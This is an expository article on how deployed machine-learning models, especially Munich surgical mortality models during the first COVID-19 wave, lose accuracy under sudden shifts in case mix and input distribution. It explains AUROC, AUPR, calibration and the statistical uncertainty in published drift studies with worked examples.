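# Robustness of deployed machine-learning models to sudden shifts in user population and input distribution

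## Sudden shifts and the measures used to judge a model

The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed the mix of patients scored by surgical risk models in Munich. These machine-learning models estimate, before each operation, how likely the patient is to die or suffer a serious complication. When a hospital postpones every operation that can wait, patients with a burst appendix or a broken hip still come in, while knee replacements are delayed. A model trained on the earlier mix of patients may then be less accurate than it was a week before, even though nobody has changed the software.

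A sudden shift is a change in the incoming data that happens within days or weeks. A model is robust to the shift to the extent that its predictions stay accurate without retraining. Judging robustness requires describing what changed and measuring how much accuracy the model lost.

### What can change

A predictive model turns inputs, X (age, blood pressure, type of operation), into a probability for some outcome, Y. The input distribution, P(X), is how often each combination of input values occurs among the cases that reach the model. P(Y|X) is the risk for given inputs: among 70-year-old emergency patients with low blood pressure, say, the share who die. The outcome rate, P(Y), is the share of all cases in which the event happens; medical authors call it prevalence. It is the average of the individual risks, weighted by how common each combination of inputs is:

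P(Y) = Σ P(Y|X = x) · P(X = x), summed over all combinations x.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in snow, which changes how the pictures look but not what counts as a car.

In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now carry a different risk. COVID-19 vaccination caused concept drift in models that predict death from the disease, because a patient from before the vaccine and one from after could have identical records but different risks. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and presents the consensus view of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened.

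The outcome rate can change too, as when a pandemic makes pneumonia more common. If cases of pneumonia look the same as before but there are more of them, the risk associated with every set of symptoms rises, by Bayes' theorem. For example, if the outcome rate goes from 1% to 2%, symptoms that used to mean a 10% risk now mean about 18%. A change in how common the disease is therefore also changes P(Y|X), so the categories of shift overlap.

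The terms for these shifts have conflicting definitions. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift, one of which requires P(Y|X) to change, the opposite of the usual meaning. They proposed the strict definition, with P(Y|X) fixed, but only for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome. Rotalinti and colleagues' regulatory definition is looser and includes any change in P(X). "Concept drift" often covers every change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. In that usage, "real" drift is a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual" drift is a change in P(X) alone. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates about twenty competing terms. Readers of a vendor's monitoring report therefore need to know which definition it follows.

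Whether an event counts as covariate shift or concept drift also depends on which inputs the model has. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to the severely ill. If severity is missing from the data and the share of severe cases rises, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as before. This appears as a change in P(Y|X), or concept drift, but would be covariate shift if severity were among the inputs.

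### How fast, and for how long

Rotalinti and colleagues say abrupt drift happens over days or weeks and gradual drift over roughly five to ten years. Types of drift also differ in how the pattern changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes gradual drift as a long period when old and new patterns coexist while the new one slowly takes over, as when machinery wears out. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns after an interval, as with holiday shopping.

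Some abrupt changes are also short-lived. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls these blip drift and defines them by a maximum duration for the departure and return together. The analyst has to choose that maximum, which is difficult for the hospital with the empty operating theatres. The postponed patients will presumably come back, but on day ten nobody knows whether that will take six weeks or a year, or whether a second wave will empty the theatres again, so the analyst can be confident that the change was temporary only after it has ended.

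### Where sudden shifts come from

The most obvious source of a sudden shift is a change in case mix, the composition of the population that a model serves. The case mix changes when operations are postponed, or when a merger brings rural practices into a city hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of a celebrity's diagnosis, after which people with few or no symptoms come in for tests.

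Lenders have the same problem with loan applicants, which Hand (2006) discussed as population drift in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. The mix of applicants changes when a bank changes its marketing, and customers' behaviour changes with prices, competition and the economy. His data covered 92,258 customers who took out two-year unsecured loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997, about 9% of whom turned out to be bad risks. A rule built on data from just before that period got worse over time at separating good risks from bad. Hand attributed the decline to changes in the customers, since the rule's coefficients had stayed the same.

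That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show whether the bank was getting different applicants or whether the same sort of applicant had begun to repay differently. Researchers have used the term "population drift" for both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list it as another name for covariate shift, while *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* classifies it as a change in P(Y|X).

Hand also showed that drift does more harm when outcomes take a long time to learn. He trained a decision tree and a much simpler linear rule on every other customer among the first 5,000. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. A bank learns who has repaid a two-year loan only after two years. By then, roughly the 40,000th customer was applying, so in practice the tree would have gone into service at about the time its advantage ran out. This drift took years, but an advertising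 campaign could plausibly change the mix of applicants in weeks.

Sudden shifts can also come from changes in what hospital staff do and measure. Models built on hospital records learn doctors' habits as well as patients' conditions. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, cites research in which, for many laboratory tests, the timing of the order was a better predictor than the result. If a hospital starts routinely ordering such a test for everyone, risk scores can rise even though no patient is sicker. Staff also produce the outcome labels. After the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight.

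Changes in how data is recorded can also cause sudden shifts. When US insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% at once, according to another study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. A Boston hospital's switch of record software is a similar case. Software changes can also affect models that read images. Rotalinti and colleagues report that a software update to mammography machines tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI system would have called back for further tests.

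Real events rarely fit within one of these groups. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, because it was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to changes in the hospital's patients during the pandemic and to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. By their account, P(X) and P(Y|X) changed at the same time.

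### Measuring performance

In this invented example, a model has scored 1,000 patients, 10 of whom later had the event. For simplicity, the model gives only three different predictions.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the event | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| 2% | 150 | 3 | 147 |
| 0.125% | 800 | 1 | 799 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

The hospital raises an alarm for the 50 patients in the top row. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of events that the alarm catches, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 6 of 50, or 12%. The other 44 alarms are false.

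AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no alarm threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs. Each of the six patients with the event in the top row outranks 946 event-free patients and ties with 44, which gives 946 + 22 = 968 points per patient. The three in the middle row get 872.5 points each, and the last one gets 399.5. The total is 8,825 points, so the AUROC is 8,825 / 9,900, or about 0.89.

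Most people would call an AUROC of 0.89 good, but 88% of the alarms are false because so few patients have the event. The alarm goes off for only 4.4% of the 990 patients without the event, but that is 44 false alarms against 6 true ones. If 500 of 1,000 patients had the event, with the scores spread within each group as before, the alarm would catch 300 events and go off falsely for about 22 people, a precision of 93%. The AUROC would still be 0.89, because it compares patients with the event to patients without it and does not depend on how many there are of each.

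Whether 44 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the benefit of a true one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that acting at a predicted risk of 10% implies a willingness to accept up to nine false alarms for each true one. The example has about seven, so by that standard the alarm is worth having. They prefer to summarize performance as net benefit, which is the number of true alarms minus the weighted number of false ones. At this threshold each false alarm counts as one ninth of a true one, so the net benefit is 6 − 44/9, or about 1.1 per 1,000 patients. Having no alarm scores zero, and treating everyone as high risk scores far below zero.

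AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all possible thresholds. In the table, precision is 12% at the first threshold, 4.5% if the alarm also covers the middle row, and 1% if it covers everyone. Weighting each figure by the recall gained at that step (60, 30 and 10 points) gives an AUPR of about 0.09. Although this is far below 0.89, it is almost nine times what random scores would get. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, the chance level of AUPR is the outcome rate, which is 0.01 here. AUPR therefore changes whenever the outcome rate changes, even if the model separates patients as well as before, so comparing AUPR before and after a shift is safe only where the outcome rate has held steady.

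There is a long-running argument over which area to trust when events are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier hold that ROC plots can deceive the eye in such data. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC is incomplete without being misleading, since it was only ever meant to measure ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reduced the dispute to a formula. Place the threshold at the score of each patient with the event in turn, and let FPR be the share of event-free patients whom the alarm then flags. The averages below run over those thresholds:

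AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPR = 1 − (1 − P(Y)) · average of (FPR ÷ share of all patients flagged)

Unlike AUROC, AUPR divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of patients the model flags. At the 12% threshold the model flags 5% of patients, so AUPR multiplies the false-positive rate by 20; at the 2% threshold it flags 20%, so AUPR multiplies the rate by 5. AUPR thus gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest scores, while AUROC weights all ranking mistakes equally. This makes AUPR suitable for a ward with time to follow up only a few alarms, but poorly suited to a screening programme that must not miss anyone. McDermott and colleagues also proved that, when outcome rates differ enough between groups, AUPR favours improvements in the group with the higher rate, which matters for a model that serves both emergency and planned patients. The published version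 of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists AUROC among the essential measures and omits AUPR.

Neither AUROC nor AUPR measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The example is perfectly calibrated in each row, because 12% of 50 is 6, 2% of 150 is 3, and 0.125% of 800 is 1. Dividing every prediction by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, and so AUROC and AUPR too, but the model would then predict one event for every ten that occur. The highest prediction would fall from 12% to 1.2%, so a doctor who acts at 10% would never act.

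Calibration also comes in degrees. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish between models that are right on average, right at each level of predicted risk, and right for every combination of inputs. They consider the last practically unachievable. For example, the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 12% might be 25 with a true risk of 4% and 25 with a true risk of 20%, and the table would look the same.

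The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower is better. When events are rare, almost any set of low predictions gets a tiny Brier score, so the score means little without a baseline. For the table, the model scores 0.0092, while predicting 1% for every patient scores 0.0099, so the model removes about 7% of the baseline's error. After the division by ten, the model's score rises to 0.0099 and nearly all of that gain is lost.

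## Why accuracy falls when the outcome rate stays the same

The outcome rate is an average of individual risks, so large changes can offset each other. A hospital may lose many of its healthiest patients and many of its sickest in the same week, or its patients may be sicker than before but receive better care. In both cases, the death rate can stay the same while a model that predicts deaths becomes less accurate.

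Accuracy can fall while the outcome rate stays the same for three main reasons. The new patients may be harder for any model to tell apart, the model may always have been wrong about a kind of patient who used to be rare, or the same inputs may now mean a different risk. All three can happen at once, but the remedies differ, and retraining does not help if the patients have only become harder to tell apart.

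### Case mix alone

Suppose a hospital's patients fall into three groups, with risks of death of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the model knows these risks exactly. The mix then moves from 70%, 22% and 8% of patients to 30%, 66% and 4%. Per 100,000 patients, that gives:

| Risk of death | Patients before | Deaths before | Patients after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70,000 | 70 | 30,000 | 30 |
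| 1% | 22,000 | 220 | 66,000 | 660 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 800 | 4,000 | 400 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,090 | 100,000 | 1,090 |

The outcome rate is 1.09% before and after the change, so the number of survivors stays at 98,910. Before the change, each patient who died in the top group ranked above the 91,710 survivors in the two lower groups and tied with the 7,200 in the same group. Counting ties as half, that is 95,310 of 98,910 comparisons, or 0.964. The same calculation gives 0.817 for a death in the middle group and 0.354 for one in the lowest. Averaging these values, weighted by the number of deaths in each group (800, 220 and 70), gives an AUROC of 0.895.

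After the change, the three figures are 0.982, 0.633 and 0.152, the weights are 400, 660 and 30, and the AUROC is 0.748. The model ranks deaths in the top group slightly better than before, but that group has only half as many deaths. Most deaths now come from the middle group, where 65,340 survivors have the same score as the patients who died.

If the hospital raises an alarm for the top group, recall falls from 73% (800 of 1,090) to 37% (400 of 1,090). Precision stays at 10% because the group's risk is still 10%. AUPR falls from 0.081 to 0.046.

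For a perfectly calibrated model, the definition of AUROC reduces to a formula that shows what has happened:

AUROC = ½ + D ÷ [4 · P(Y) · (1 − P(Y))]

Here D is the average difference in risk between two patients drawn at random. So with P(Y) fixed, AUROC depends only on how spread out the risks are. In the example, D shrinks from 1.70 to 1.07 percentage points. If the mix moved the other way, AUROC would rise from 0.748 to 0.895, but the model would be no better. Putting a model's own predictions for the new patients into the formula gives the AUROC to expect if those predictions are right. Statisticians call this the model-based c-statistic, and *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* uses it to gauge the effect of case mix on a model for patients with a burst brain aneurysm.

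Retraining cannot reverse this drop in AUROC. The model already gives every patient the true risk for their inputs, and no other ranking built on the same inputs has a higher expected AUROC. A new model trained on a million of the new patients would learn the same three risks. Only a new input could help, such as a blood test that separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients among the 66,000 in the middle group.

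Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, make this distinction by counting a shift only if a model trained on the new year's data beats the previous year's model on the new year's patients. By their definition, the three-group example contains no shift. They tested 1,010 prediction tasks from a US insurer's records for 2015 to 2020 and found a shift for the population as a whole in 9.7% of the tasks and for some subgroup in 93.0%. The higher figure does not mean that most patients were affected, because they used an algorithm to search for the subgroups that the old model served worst.

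Calibration and ranking, which AUROC measures, respond differently to a change in case mix. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, provided that every kind of new patient also occurred among the old ones. He expects this pattern in prognosis, where the inputs (age, cholesterol) are causes of the outcome. A changed AUROC is then not in itself a reason to refit the model, but a marked change in calibration should be investigated. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so he defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the disease is. AUROC then stays the same, but calibration gets worse.

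To test the idea, van Amsterdam compared the AUROCs from 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models with those first published for the models. The relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) provides further evidence from lending. Xu studied a model, retrained every January, that predicts which US mortgage borrowers will repay early, usually to refinance. The simulations kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments but randomly redrew which loans were repaid early, holding the relationship between score and repayment fixed. They reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUROC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57–100%) and 70% from 2016 to 2025 (48–100%).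 Most of the variation can therefore be explained without a change in how borrowers behaved at a given score. Some of it reflects chance in which loans were repaid early, rather than case mix. The method is also rough. For a model left unchanged from 2015, the simulated variance was 2.7 times the actual variance.

A change in population mix can even reverse which of two models has the higher AUROC. AUROC compares patients across groups as well as within them, so a model can rank patients well within every group and still rank patients from different groups badly. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, used four sets of questions to test 35 methods of scoring how unsure a language model is of its answers. In 66 pairs of methods, one had the higher AUROC on all four sets but the lower AUROC on some mixture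 of them. Some of those mixtures may never occur in practice, but a hospital that chose between two models using last year's patients should not assume that the one it chose is still better.

### A model that is only approximately right

Van Amsterdam's guarantee requires a model that is right for every combination of inputs, but real models are approximations. Training minimises the average error over the training cases, so a model fits common kinds of case closely but can be very wrong on rare ones, because their errors add little to the average.

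Fitting a straight line to a curve shows the effect. Let blood pressure, x, be the only input, coded −1 for low, 0 for normal and 1 for high. Suppose 2% of patients with normal pressure die and 4% of the others, so the risk in percent is 2 + 2x². Before the shift, 2% of patients had low pressure, 50% normal and 48% high. The least-squares line for these patients predicts risks of 0.7%, 2.3% and 3.9%. It greatly underestimates the risk at low pressure, but few patients had low pressure. The line's AUROC is 0.579, close to the 0.586 that predicting the true risks would give.

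Now the mix changes to 25% low, 50% normal and 25% high, and the death rate stays at 3%. Half the patients still have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 4%, so ranking them by true risk would still give an AUC of 0.586. The line's AUC drops to 0.500, the same as chance, because it puts a quarter of the patients at the bottom of the ranking when they belong at the top. It also predicts an average risk of 2.3%, although 3% die. Before the change, a developer comparing the two models would have seen a difference of 0.007 and probably kept the simpler one.

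More data of the old kind would not have helped. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) credits Shimodaira (2000) with the classic result that when a model cannot represent the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, training finds the best approximation for the training inputs, which can differ drastically from the best one for the new inputs. Importance weighting changes which approximation training finds by giving more weight to old cases whose inputs are more common in the new population. When the model can represent the true relationship, the two approximations are the same. For a large class of such problems, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary fitting to the old data alone is already the best approach.

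A flexible model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, can therefore avoid the problem by fitting the curve. But Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that flexible models can have the wrong shape too, for example if they are built to fit smooth changes and the true risk jumps. They extended Shimodaira's result to that case for kernel methods, a family of flexible models. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) derives how fast such models learn when trained with importance weights, with guarantees that depend on how much more common some inputs become.

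The old data must also cover the new patients. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) makes this a condition for using a nonlinear model safely under covariate shift. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain that with unlimited data and some overlap between the populations, training recovers the correct risks everywhere, but with limited data the estimates are most accurate for the kinds of patients most common in the old data. In the blood pressure example, 10,000 old patients would include 200 with low pressure, of whom about 8 died. A flexible model would estimate their risk at about 4%, but 8 deaths are compatible with a true risk of roughly 2% to 8%.

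Evidence from real models points the same way, but it has limits. Davis and colleagues tested several kinds of model for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) reports that in that study neural networks handled changes in case mix relatively well, random forests (averages of many decision trees) moderately well, and most logistic regressions badly. But those changes happened over nine years, and the outcome rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) reports that AUROC stayed near 0.75 throughout, while every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The study is therefore mainly about gradual loss of calibration, and is weak evidence on how well flexible models rank patients after a sudden shift.

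### The same inputs, a different risk

*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* warns that a flexible model can learn shortcuts that depend on one institution or its way of measuring. These shortcuts fail when the practice behind them changes. Such a change is concept drift, and it can go unnoticed when the outcome rate stays the same.

When the patient mix changes, a stable death rate can be a sign that the risk within groups has changed too. Suppose that 0.5% of elective patients and 3% of emergency patients die. With 80% elective and 20% emergency patients, the overall death rate is 0.4% + 0.6% = 1.0%. If the mix moves to 70% and 30% and each group's risk stays the same, the rate rises to 0.35% + 0.9% = 1.25%. If the rate stays at 1.0% instead, the risk in at least one group must have fallen. The emergency risk might now be about 2.2%, or both risks might be down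 by a fifth, to 0.4% and 2.4%. A model that still uses the old risks will predict 125 deaths per 10,000 patients, but only 100 will occur.

The rate cannot show why the risk fell. The emergencies may now include milder cases, or similar patients may survive more often because the wards are less crowded. More patients may instead be dying after discharge, which a model of deaths in hospital doesn't count.

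Inputs that reflect doctors' habits are especially likely to change meaning. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of units of red blood cells ordered before surgery among the inputs that its best models shared. An order for blood predicts death because staff order blood for major operations, not because the order itself makes anyone more likely to die. The share of patients with such an order rose from 27.0% in 2014–2019 to 30.9% in January to March 2020 and 37.7% in April and May 2020, the first wave of the pandemic.

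Suppose, for illustration, that the whole rise was precaution, although bigger operations may explain part of it. Of 10,000 patients, 2,700 used to have blood ordered, and 81 of them died (3%), compared with 19 of the other 7,300 (0.26%). Staff then begin to order blood for 1,100 more patients, whose risk is still 0.26%, so about 3 of them die. The group with orders now has 84 deaths among 3,800 patients, or 2.2%. Nobody's chance of dying has changed, and there are still 100 deaths. Yet a model that relies on blood orders now predicts 130 deaths, and its AUROC drops from 0.77 to 0.73. Retraining would help here, since the new data reflect the lower average risk among patients with orders.

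The meaning of a missing test can also change. The Munich models had an extra input for each measurement that some patients lacked, recording whether staff had taken it. If doctors measure C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, only when they suspect a problem, a missing value suggests a healthy patient. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the few missing values may belong to patients rushed into surgery before anyone could draw blood, so a missing value would then suggest a patient at higher risk.

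Changes in record-keeping are easy to misdate. Kagerbauer and colleagues' data, which are divided into finer time periods, suggest that most of the improvement in recording came before the pandemic. The ASA score, a grade for how ill a patient is before surgery, was missing for 29.8% of patients in 2014–2019, 16.3% in the three months before the first wave, and 19.5% during it. C-reactive protein was missing for 46.4%, 39.1% and 39.0% in the same periods. Andonov and colleagues thought that anaesthetists began to record the ASA score more often when the pandemic began, because a comparison with a six-year average made the change look sudden.

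A change in medical practice can also change what the recorded outcome means. Ji and colleagues give the example of cancer screening that starts at age 45 instead of 50. Doctors then find cancers in people aged 45 to 50 that would have gone unrecorded before. A model trained on the earlier records will miss these cancers, even though the disease is no more common at that age than it was.

### What a stable outcome rate rules out

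Kagerbauer and colleagues found that their models lost accuracy while mortality stayed at about 1%. They concluded from the stable mortality that neither the outcome rate nor the probability of the outcome given the inputs was likely to have changed. The first conclusion is reasonable, allowing for chance variation. The second doesn't follow, because the risks for given inputs can change and still average out, as in the example of the blood orders. In the same paper, they report that their best models before and during the first wave mostly used different inputs, and they interpret this as a sign of concept drift.

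The first wave had 22 deaths among 2,251 patients, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Andonov and colleagues report that elective patients fell from 72.6% to 66.8% of the total and emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8%. This shift is smaller than the one in the invented example, which should have raised the rate by a quarter. Two months of deaths at one hospital are too few to show whether a rise of that size took place.

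With enough cases, a stable outcome rate rules out a change in case mix for a purely diagnostic model, where case mix in van Amsterdam's sense is the outcome rate itself. It rules out far less for a prognostic model, but it is more informative when compared with the model's average prediction. If the model was right for every kind of patient and only the mix has changed, the average prediction must still match the outcome rate, as in the three-group example. So if the average prediction changes and the outcome rate doesn't, some of the predicted risks must be wrong. If neither changes, some predicted risks may still be wrong, because errors in the predictions can also cancel out.

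A stable AUROC and a stable outcome rate don't prove that a model still works well either. AUROC rises when patients' risks vary more and falls when the inputs are less strongly linked to the outcome. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated both changes together in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. When both occur, a model can keep its original AUROC even though its inputs predict death less well.

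## How far performance fell in one hospital, and how certain that is

Kagerbauer and colleagues measured the drop in performance at a Munich hospital by training hundreds of models on patients from before 2020, then testing them on patients from just before and during the first wave of COVID-19. Most models did worse during the wave. But only 22 of the first-wave patients died, so the size of the drop is much less certain than the paper's p-values suggest.

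### The models and the two test periods

The models predicted death in hospital after an operation. The training data covered 102,666 operations, excluding heart surgery, from June 2014 to December 2019, and included only the first operation of each hospital stay. The researchers derived 2,775 inputs from about 12,000 recorded items. These inputs were all known before surgery and included medicines, laboratory values and codes for the type of operation.

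H2O AutoML, a tool that builds models automatically, trained 649 models from six families in 125 hours of computing, using randomly chosen settings. Of these, 269 were unmodified, and the other 380 were used to test three precautions in training, none of which prevented the drop in performance.

The first test group had 4,802 patients from January to March 2020, of whom 49 died (1.02%). The second had 2,251 patients from April and May 2020, of whom 22 died (0.98%). The table gives mean results for the unmodified models. The "held-out" columns show results on the 20% of the 2014–2019 data that the researchers kept for validation.

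| Model family | Models | AUROC, held-out | AUROC, Jan–Mar | AUROC, Apr–May | AUPR, held-out | AUPR, Jan–Mar | AUPR, Apr–May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 32 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| XGBoost | 198 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
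| Neural network | 22 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Stacked ensemble | 14 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All | 269 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Between the two test periods, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the mean AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07. Both measures fell for every model family. The means mostly reflect XGBoost, which accounted for 198 of the 269 models. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The stacked ensembles, which combine the predictions of other models, had the highest AUROC in both periods.

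An AUPR of 0.07 is still about seven times the chance level. Kagerbauer and colleagues worried that false alarms could send patients to high-dependency beds when the hospital had none to spare.

The patients also changed. Kagerbauer and colleagues report that the median age rose from 56 to 58 and the median number of specialist consultations before surgery from two to three. The upper quartile of C-reactive protein rose by nearly half. Their breakdown by reason for admission is hard to use because it labels about a fifth of all patients as organ donors. A sister study at the same hospital, by Andonov and colleagues, describes the surgery more clearly. Neurosurgery grew from 9.6% of cases before the pandemic to 14.0% in the first wave, head and neck surgery shrank from 23.4% to 17.9%, and operations outside regular hours rose from 7.3% to 9.1%.

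### The same 22 deaths, scored 269 times

Kagerbauer and colleagues used a paired t-test to check whether the fall could be due to chance, comparing each model's value from before the wave with its value during it. The p-value was below 0.001 for all 269 models together and for four of the six families.

This test treats the models as the sample, so it shows that the fall did not depend on which models the tool happened to build. It cannot show that a different 2,251 patients would have produced the same fall, because every model scored the same patients, 22 of whom died. If a few of those 22 died unexpectedly, nearly every model will have ranked their risk too low.

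The p-values also depend on how many models the tool built. The 14 stacked ensembles lost 4.7% of their AUROC on average, with a p-value below 0.001. The random forests lost slightly more, 5.0%, but there were only two of them and the p-value was 0.14. Building more XGBoost models would have made the evidence look stronger without adding any patients.

*GazeRIB* (2026), a study of models that read chest X-rays, handles the same problem more carefully. It also runs a paired test across models, but explains that the test checks only whether the differences are consistently in the same direction. It then resamples the patients to see how much the result depends on which patients were included.

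Each death in Munich had a large effect on the AUROC, which is the average, across the 22 patients who died, of the share of survivors each one outranked. A drop from 0.92 to 0.87 means that the 22 shares add up to about 1.1 less. Three patients who outranked 55% of the survivors instead of 92% would be enough to cause it.

A standard error puts this into numbers. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give a formula that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. When events are rare, it simplifies to roughly this, with A for the AUROC:

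SE² ≈ A(1 − A) · [(1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A)] ÷ (2 × number of events)

The number of survivors no longer appears in the formula, so thousands of extra survivors barely improve the precision. The standard error is 0.020 for an AUROC of 0.92 with 49 deaths, and 0.039 for an AUROC of 0.87 with 22 deaths. The two periods have different patients, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.020² + 0.039²), or 0.044. The fall of 0.05 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.04 (a small improvement) to 0.14 (a severe loss). This calculation is for a single typical model, but averaging over 269 models reduces the uncertainty only a little because they all share the same patients.

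### What the sister study adds

Andonov and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on data from before the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.951 (95% interval 0.941–0.962) on held-out patients from that period and 0.914 (0.871–0.957) in the first wave. These intervals reflect the number of patients.

The intervals overlap, but estimates whose intervals overlap slightly can still differ by a statistically significant amount, so it is better to calculate the difference directly. The interval widths imply standard errors of about 0.005 and 0.022. The estimated fall is 0.037, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.08 and a p-value of about 0.10. These data suggest that performance fell, but they do not establish it.

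The standard error of 0.022 is smaller than the 0.032 that the general formula gives for this model, so the formula may also overstate the uncertainty in Kagerbauer and colleagues' result. Even if that result's standard errors were reduced in the same proportion, the interval would still just include zero.

Both papers use the same 2,251 first-wave patients and the same 22 deaths, so neither independently confirms the other.

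The later results are more informative because they come from new patients. The unchanged XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.931 from June to September 2020 and 0.944 in each of the next two periods. This pattern would appear if the patients changed temporarily, or if the first period's 22 deaths happened to be unusually hard to predict and later deaths were more typical.

Andonov and colleagues' model clearly raised more false alarms in the first wave. At a fixed alarm threshold, it had raised them for 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic, and it did so for 10.6% (interval 9.4–12.0%) of the 2,229 survivors in the first wave. That is about 236 false alarms in two months, instead of the 163 expected at the earlier rate. The alarm caught 17 of the 22 deaths in the first wave, or 77%, compared with 72% before. With so few deaths, the interval for that 77% is 55–92%, so the hospital could not be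 sure whether the alarm was missing more deaths. More false alarms are to be expected when patients are older and sicker, even if the model still ranks them by risk as well as before.

### Why AUPR fell so much further

AUPR fell by more than two thirds, which looks far more alarming than the fall in AUROC but is the less reliable figure. Each first-wave death again has a weight of 1/22, but Boyd, Eng and Page point out in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* that precision near the top of the ranking varies a lot from sample to sample. If the highest-scored patient dies, precision at that point is 1, and that death alone adds 0.045 to the AUPR. The models' mean AUPR for the whole first wave was only 0.07, whereas a model whose four highest-scored patients had all died would have had an AUPR of at least 0.18.

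Boyd and colleagues recommend an interval calculated on the log-odds scale, where n is the number of events:

logit(AUPR) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n · AUPR · (1 − AUPR))

Andonov and colleagues' XGBoost model had an AUPR of 0.074 in the first wave, which included 22 deaths. With n set to those 22 deaths, the formula gives an interval of 0.016 to 0.28. The published interval is 0.064 to 0.086, which is what the formula gives if n is all 2,251 patients. The sister study's AUPR intervals are therefore far too narrow.

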